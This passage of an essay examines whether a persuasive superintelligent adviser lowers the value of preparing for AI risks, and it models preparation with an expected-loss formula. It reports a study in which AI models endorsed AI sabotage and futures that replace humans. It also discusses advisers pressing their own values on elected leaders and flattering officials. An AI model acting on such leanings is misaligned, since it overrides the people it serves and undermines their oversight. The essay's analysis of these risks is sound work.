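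MacAskill called this a great argument but wasn't sure it works. AI learns from text written by people with goals, so a system without goals might pick up an unpredictable one later, and giving it a broad, benign goal could be safer. An AI trained to obey every order might also take on other traits of people who do so, such as a lack of conscience. He thought that experiments would have to settle the matter. If they show that purely obedient AI is safer, developers will have a strong reason to build advisers that campaign only when someone tells them to.

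### Ways round the dilemma

Honest argument may suffice more often than the dilemma implies. Judging by the persuasion experiments, the adviser would lose little influence by refusing to lie. It would lose more if it were ordered to drop the subject, because most of AI's effect on opinions wears off within months. A president who was wavering in January and then banned the topic might be firmly opposed again by the autumn.

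The rules may also permit more forceful advocacy than they seem to. Since a user can ask OpenAI's models to take a side, the president could order the adviser to argue against her as hard as it can. A reluctant president may not want to, but senators, opposition parties and campaign groups could each have an AI system make the case for the agreement. The rules that *SpecEval* reproduces allow general persuasive content for or against a politician or party. These people would be bypassing the president, as people do in any democracy, without any AI disobeying anyone.

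It would be hard to argue that such a campaign would not be permitted, but it needs more than one wise adviser in the president's office. Enough of the president's opponents must have access to capable AI and want the agreement, and her supporters will use AI to argue back.

A legislature could also authorise an adviser to do more. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is a human precedent. It publishes independent forecasts of the public finances whether or not the chancellor likes them. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office. The pound and government bonds fell sharply, though the missing forecast was only one of the things that alarmed investors. The government reversed most of the cuts, and Truss resigned within two months of taking office. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring the office to assess major tax and spending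 measures even if the Treasury doesn't ask it to.

Legislators could give an AI adviser a similar duty to publish its view of important treaties, and could let it testify at hearings or answer voters' questions. They could hardly authorise it to manipulate officials, since a public debate would warn those officials. They would also have to pass the law over the objections of leaders whom the published advice might embarrass. If the legislators are reluctant too, someone must persuade them without the powers the law would grant.

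### Whose policy counts as wise?

The discussion so far assumes that the adviser is right and the reluctant official is wrong. Suppose instead that the adviser and a reluctant president both put the chance of a disastrous probe race at 10%. The adviser considers that far too high. The president thinks the chance to settle other star systems is worth the risk, and said so when she ran for office. She has made no factual mistake, and an adviser that kept pushing would be trying to replace her values with its own, or with those of its makers.

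Even a well-meaning adviser could easily do this. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), researchers had language models simulate votes on US policy issues both as delegates, who vote as their constituents wish, and as trustees, who vote as they judge best for their constituents. When the models acted as trustees and gave more weight to people's long-term interests, their votes came closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but showed a stronger bias towards the models' own default positions on issues without clear agreement.

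An adviser that pressed officials to let more laboratories test for a new virus would therefore probably be pushing for the right policy. But experts have no consensus on who should settle other stars, so the policy an adviser considers wise there could be little more than its default view.

Voters may not share those defaults. For *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked AI models about AI strategy and the long-term future, and found their preferences surprisingly similar on many questions. The models seemed relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, sometimes even when the change isn't voluntary. Some endorsed extreme measures by AI systems, including sabotage, to prevent perceived threats from AI. This was a two-week exploratory project, and answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how a model would advise a president.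 But if rival systems share these leanings, she would learn little from their agreement on a contested policy.

Very few people now shape these leanings. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of AI companies decide how much discretion their systems have and how they use it, and that only a few people work on this, even in the leading companies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the aim of AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". The company has asked the public where they disagree with the new version, but it still writes the final text. If the adviser could press its views on heads of state, the people who shaped those views would have an influence over these leaders that no voter had approved.

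MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones, and people with very different politics might accept that. They also ask what an AI should do in a harder case, where it has been told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide how confident the AI must be before it refuses. If the AI needs too much confidence, it may help a president break the law, and if it needs too little, it may block lawful orders from an elected leader.

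When officials disagree about values, the adviser can still separate factual disputes from value disputes, explain the downsides of each side's position, and look for a compromise. Forethought's draft would have it disagree more readily when the stakes are high, based on uncontroversial principles such as the common good and proper process. But officials often disagree about what the common good is, and some will present self-interest as principle. A senator whose donors plan to sell interstellar travel will probably talk about the freedom to explore. The adviser could take him at his word, which would leave the donors' influence untouched, or it could decide for itself which senators were sincere, a power that few legislatures would knowingly give it.

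## If persuasion would work, does preparation matter less?

Even if the adviser were allowed to press its case, and officials listened, agreed and acted in time, the "just persuade them" argument would still depend on the judgement that preparing in advance is then worth less. That seems right for preparation that would solve the problem in another way, which is unnecessary if persuasion is enough. But some preparation is part of what makes persuasion work.

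A household near a good fire brigade has less need for its own extinguisher, which matters mostly when the brigade doesn't come. Economists call the brigade and the extinguisher substitutes. The brigade and a street hydrant are complements, because each makes the other more useful, so a better brigade still needs the hydrant.

A stockpile of protective masks saves lives even if ministers ignore every warning about a pandemic, though it adds less if they act on the warnings in time. By contrast, a secure computer system on which a minister can show the adviser classified files protects nobody by itself, but it makes persuasion more likely to succeed.

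### A formula for the value of preparing

Let L be the loss at stake, such as the damage from a race to launch interstellar probes. Let s be the chance that persuasion succeeds without preparation, and δ the amount that preparation adds to that chance. Let d be the share of the loss that preparation prevents when persuasion fails. For simplicity, assume that successful persuasion prevents the whole loss.

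Without preparation, the expected loss is (1 − s)L. With preparation, persuasion fails with probability 1 − s − δ, and a share 1 − d of the loss then remains, so the expected loss is (1 − s − δ)(1 − d)L. Preparation is worth the difference between the two, which simplifies to

L[δ + (1 − s − δ)d]

The table uses invented values, with d = 0.3 throughout.

| Chance that persuasion succeeds unaided (s) | Amount preparation adds (δ) | Worth of preparation |
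|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.24L |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06L |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.13L |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.03L |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43L |

If preparation is only a substitute for persuasion (δ = 0), the argument's inference is correct. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the value of preparing by three-quarters, from 0.24L to 0.06L. But if preparation also raises the chance that persuasion works from 0.8 to 0.9, its value is 0.13L, more than twice the 0.06L it would have as only a substitute.

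The value of preparation depends heavily on how likely the adviser is to persuade officials unaided. Someone who expects a superintelligence to succeed 90% of the time may be picturing ministers who already have secure systems and years of experience with AI advice. If the chance without that preparation is only 50%, preparing adds 40 percentage points and is worth 0.43L. If the adviser would succeed 90% of the time unaided and preparation can't raise that, preparing is worth 0.03L. Two people who both expect persuasion to work nine times out of ten can therefore differ by a factor of about 14 in how much they value preparation.

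A more persuasive adviser can make preparation more valuable. Suppose 40% of leaders would consult the adviser, and secure systems and training would raise this to 60%. If the adviser persuades 30% of the leaders who consult it, the extra access adds 6 percentage points to its overall chance of success. If it persuades 90% of them, the same access adds 18 points. Contrary to the "just persuade them" argument, getting leaders to consult the adviser is three times as valuable when the adviser is three times as persuasive.

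Preparation can never be worth more than (1 − s)L, the loss that would remain with unaided persuasion. At s = 0.99 that is only 0.01L, and someone sure of that value of s could reasonably stop preparing for most problems. But the adviser would have to succeed 99 times in 100 without anyone having made its task easier.

### Costs, harms and doubtful benefits

The formula leaves out the cost of preparing. If L is $1 trillion, even 0.06L is $60 billion, which would justify a large programme. But people who work on one danger can't spend the same hours on another. If each doubling of effort brings the same additional benefit, the best amount of effort is proportional to what preparation is worth. If that value falls by three-quarters, the problem should still get about a quarter as much effort as before.

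Some preparation is little burden unless it turns out to be necessary. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules on space resources that would take effect only after an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door.

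Preparation can also do harm, and Leicht fears that detailed policy for poorly understood systems would. For example, a hasty law against AI manipulation might also keep officials from using honest advisers. Suppose the law prevents 10% of the loss when persuasion fails, but lowers the chance that persuasion works by five percentage points. If s is 0.2, the law is still worth 0.035L. If s is 0.8, it does net damage of 0.025L, because it hinders persuasion that would probably have worked. People who are confident in persuasion therefore have good reason to oppose clumsy preparation.

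d may also be low. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that research begun now is very unlikely to settle questions such as the welfare of AI systems within a decade, because philosophers have made little progress on comparable problems in 300 years. If that is right, such research would prevent hardly any of the loss, however likely persuasion is to fail. The essay argues for pausing AI development instead, which is another form of preparation, though it says a pause is probably not achievable. Its argument against research is also much stronger for philosophical research than for building telescopes that can detect a secret launch.

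A commenter under that essay defended deferral with the familiar argument that an autonomous superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the other problems itself. This may be true, but the "just persuade them" argument is about an adviser, not a ruler that acts on its own values without needing anyone's consent.

Finally, d and s may be related. A president who ignores a superintelligent adviser may also ignore a treaty, so preparation could fail in the cases where it was supposed to help. Substitutes for persuasion should therefore be designed to work under leaders who don't listen. An existing stockpile or a rule that courts can enforce meets this requirement fairly well, but a plan that the president must choose to activate does not.

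### Work that can wait

The case for deferring work is strongest where AI will soon do far more of it than people can now, such as searching for drug candidates by hand, an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late in the technological explosion.

Even here they would like a few people to develop expertise, since these technologies could affect other problems. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he wanted at least one person with deep knowledge of each neglected subject, partly so that others would know whom to ask. Deferring work on nanotechnology would then mean supporting a few specialists now and leaving most of the work until later.

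Drug searches can wait whether or not an adviser is persuasive, but if it is, some other tasks can wait too. Suppose a technical standard for AI-designed medicines will matter only in ten years, ministers would lose nothing by adopting it, and it has no organised opponents. Ministers haven't adopted it because nobody has explained it to them. Rather than spend two years getting their attention, it seems sensible for campaigners to wait for an adviser that ministers already consult, which could explain the standard in an afternoon.

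The example works because ignorance is the only obstacle and delay does no harm. An agreement between rival countries to share power is poorly suited to waiting, because the chance to make it may pass before the adviser is available.

### The preparation that persuasion depends on

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend several kinds of preparation that would improve the advice or make leaders more likely to use it. These mostly raise δ in the formula. A defender of the "just persuade them" argument should want this preparation more than most people do.

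**Secure tools for officials.** In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States or Britain could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. The US military's use of AI in the Iran conflict suggests that governments have since closed part of this gap. Agencies can narrow it further by revising their security requirements, negotiating confidentiality agreements that cover future models, and training staff before a crisis.

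Leaders also need practice using AI. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he would like politicians to wake up to a short AI briefing on what had happened while they slept, followed by lessons suited to what they already knew. He thought they would need to be familiar with such a product in advance. Wiblin, his interviewer, said that he didn't have time to work out how each new model could help with his own job, and that a prime minister would find it even harder to take a week off to learn.

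Some of this will happen anyway, because companies want to sell to governments and officials want help. Only the part that would not otherwise happen counts towards δ. A defender could not easily rely on the adviser to persuade officials to adopt it, because they would have to start listening to it first. An earlier, less capable AI system might persuade them, which would make training officials easier but not unnecessary.

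People can also get good strategic advice from AI sooner by collecting high-quality data and writing well-defined questions for it to work on. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* estimates that a deliberate effort could bring forward AI that is competent at big-picture strategy by three to six months. If technology were advancing at ten times its usual pace, six months would contain five years' worth of change.

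The proposal depends on strategic judgement lagging behind skills that are easier to train. Forethought expects this because correct answers are hard to establish, good human judges are rare, and the training data contain few examples of excellent strategic thinking. Developers would probably need dozens of times more human ratings of arguments than one existing dataset provides. The estimate of three to six months is a guess, and companies may improve strategic reasoning without outside help. Still, the project addresses the possibility that AI will create dangers before it can advise on them.

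Forethought also suggests asking decision-makers for soft commitments to draw on AI's strategic insights where appropriate. A president who had promised to hear the adviser out would be somewhat easier to persuade, though such a promise is easy to abandon when the advice is unwelcome.

**Wider access.** If only a president and a few company heads have a superintelligent adviser, nobody else can easily check what it tells them or hold them to account for ignoring it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want as many people as possible to have access, as long as this doesn't spread dangerous knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon. They suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

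Wider access to advisers helps persuasion when a leader's consent isn't enough. Senators with their own advisers can test the president's claims about the probe agreement, and voters can ask what they would lose from a refusal. But wider access also gives opponents better arguments and makes misuse easier to attempt, so its benefit is less certain than that of giving a willing minister a secure computer.

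Even an excellent AI system may flatter the official it advises. MacAskill compared a president surrounded by cronies and yes-men with one whose expert advisers disagree with each other and push back. Early work on written specifications for AI behaviour could make the second kind of adviser the norm.

Specifications do little if nobody checks that models follow them. Forethought therefore proposes an independent organisation that would test models for honesty, concern for others and appropriate refusals. It would compare their behaviour with their developers' published rules, including in long conversations with real people and in situations where many AI systems interact. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if governments could verify that a rival's AI follows a known specification, they would have a better idea of how threatening it was and might find it easier to sign a treaty.

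A leader who cares about the public needs less persuading and is more likely to let an adviser speak freely. Voters can help elect such leaders, and journalists can expose bad behaviour by politicians and company heads. Governments can hire more people who understand AI by paying experts better and accepting skilled applicants without formal qualifications.

Machine-learning researchers have influence that they will soon lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a coalition of researchers who would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed red lines, as does Forethought. The researchers' threat to resign is powerful only while employers need them, and employers will need them much less once AI can do the research. Forethought warns that such a coalition could backfire.

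A dispute about deferral in general raised the same question of who is in charge. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* warns that the first person to control an obedient superintelligence could use it to take over the world. A commenter replied that an AI aligned with a person's considered values would solve all the other problems from that person's point of view, leaving "a very high-stakes version of getting the person you want elected president". The author answered that power-hungry people would almost certainly win such a contest.

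That answer is probably too pessimistic, because institutions sometimes restrain ambitious people. But if the commenter is right, the choice of leader matters more as alignment and persuasion improve.

### Today's officials need persuading too

A defender can reply that preparation also faces political resistance. A new law needs legislators' votes, and the people asking for those votes today are less persuasive than a superintelligence would be. If the adviser couldn't overcome that resistance, we should expect today's campaigners to fail too.

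This is a serious objection. If there is only a 30% chance that officials will accept a plan worth 0.13L once adopted, its expected value at the start of the campaign is about 0.04L, before subtracting the campaign's cost.

The objection gets stronger if the officials who accept preparation are the ones who would have listened to the adviser anyway. Suppose persuasion would succeed 95% of the time in half of countries and 20% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 57.5%, so a substitute with d = 0.3 looks worth about 0.13L per country. But if only the receptive countries adopt it, it is worth 0.015L in each of them and nothing in the others.

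The best reason to prepare even if persuasion would work is that officials change. A receptive president can sign a treaty or fund an independent watchdog this year, and a reluctant successor would then have to undo it. Preparation can make one government's commitments last into the next, which persuasion can't do unless someone turns it into a law or an institution. Successors can repeal laws and leave treaties, but in many countries that requires votes they may not have.

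Some officials are also easier to reach than the objection assumes. A commenter under *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, who had no machine learning degree, described lobbying three Arizona politicians. According to the commenter, a member of Congress had quietly come to support a ban on superintelligence, a state legislator had introduced an AI transparency bill, and a state senator had become visibly concerned. This is weak evidence, since it is one campaigner's account and none of the three successes had yet produced a law, but it suggests that a persistent amateur can get some politicians' attention without superhuman eloquence.

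Much of the preparation described in the previous section needs no legislation. Researchers can build tests of AI honesty, companies can improve their specifications, and charities can pay for training data. These projects still need somebody's cooperation, but a president who dislikes the probe agreement has little reason to block them.

### Expecting a rescue

People may also prepare less because they expect the adviser to rescue them. This resembles what economists call moral hazard, in which insured people take less care. Believing that persuasion will work could then make it less likely to work. In the earlier example, persuasion succeeds 90% of the time with preparation and 50% without. If everyone hears "90%" and stops preparing, the chance falls to 50%.

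*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) describes an extreme case of such reasoning. Some people argue for making known risks such as climate change worse in the short term to build a superintelligence that will then solve them. The paper concludes that the evidence that such an AI is close is too weak to justify taking substantial risks for it. METR's findings on the speed of research at Anthropic make superintelligence look closer than it did in 2025, but governments would still have to adopt any climate policy it recommended.

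Wiblin points out in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI companies have their own rescue plan, which is to redirect AI labour towards alignment and security when their systems begin to improve rapidly. When he wrote, none had committed a specific share of that labour, and competition would give each a reason to use it to build better AI instead. A company that expects to do the safety work later can feel that it has a plan without giving anything up now.

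These cases show people relying on a later rescue, but they don't measure how much less people do because they expect one. A defender can fairly say that some of the lost effort would have been wasted, as extra years of manual drug searches would be. It is rational to do less when better help is coming, and the mistake is to overestimate that help or forget what it depends on.

Belief in superintelligence can also increase effort. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the world would be acting very differently if it took seriously even a significant chance of an intelligence explosion, and that he would then feel a lot better about it. Those who work hardest on preparation mostly expect superintelligence. The average minister neglects the subject because she has never thought about it, and hearing that a powerful adviser may arrive within a few years could give her a reason to start.

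That probably depends on what else she hears. If she is told that the adviser can help if her department is able to use it, she has a procurement problem to solve this year, but being told that the adviser will sort it out leaves her with nothing to do. Companies could make their own promise more concrete by naming the share of AI labour they will redirect, saying what will trigger the change, and letting outsiders check that it happens.
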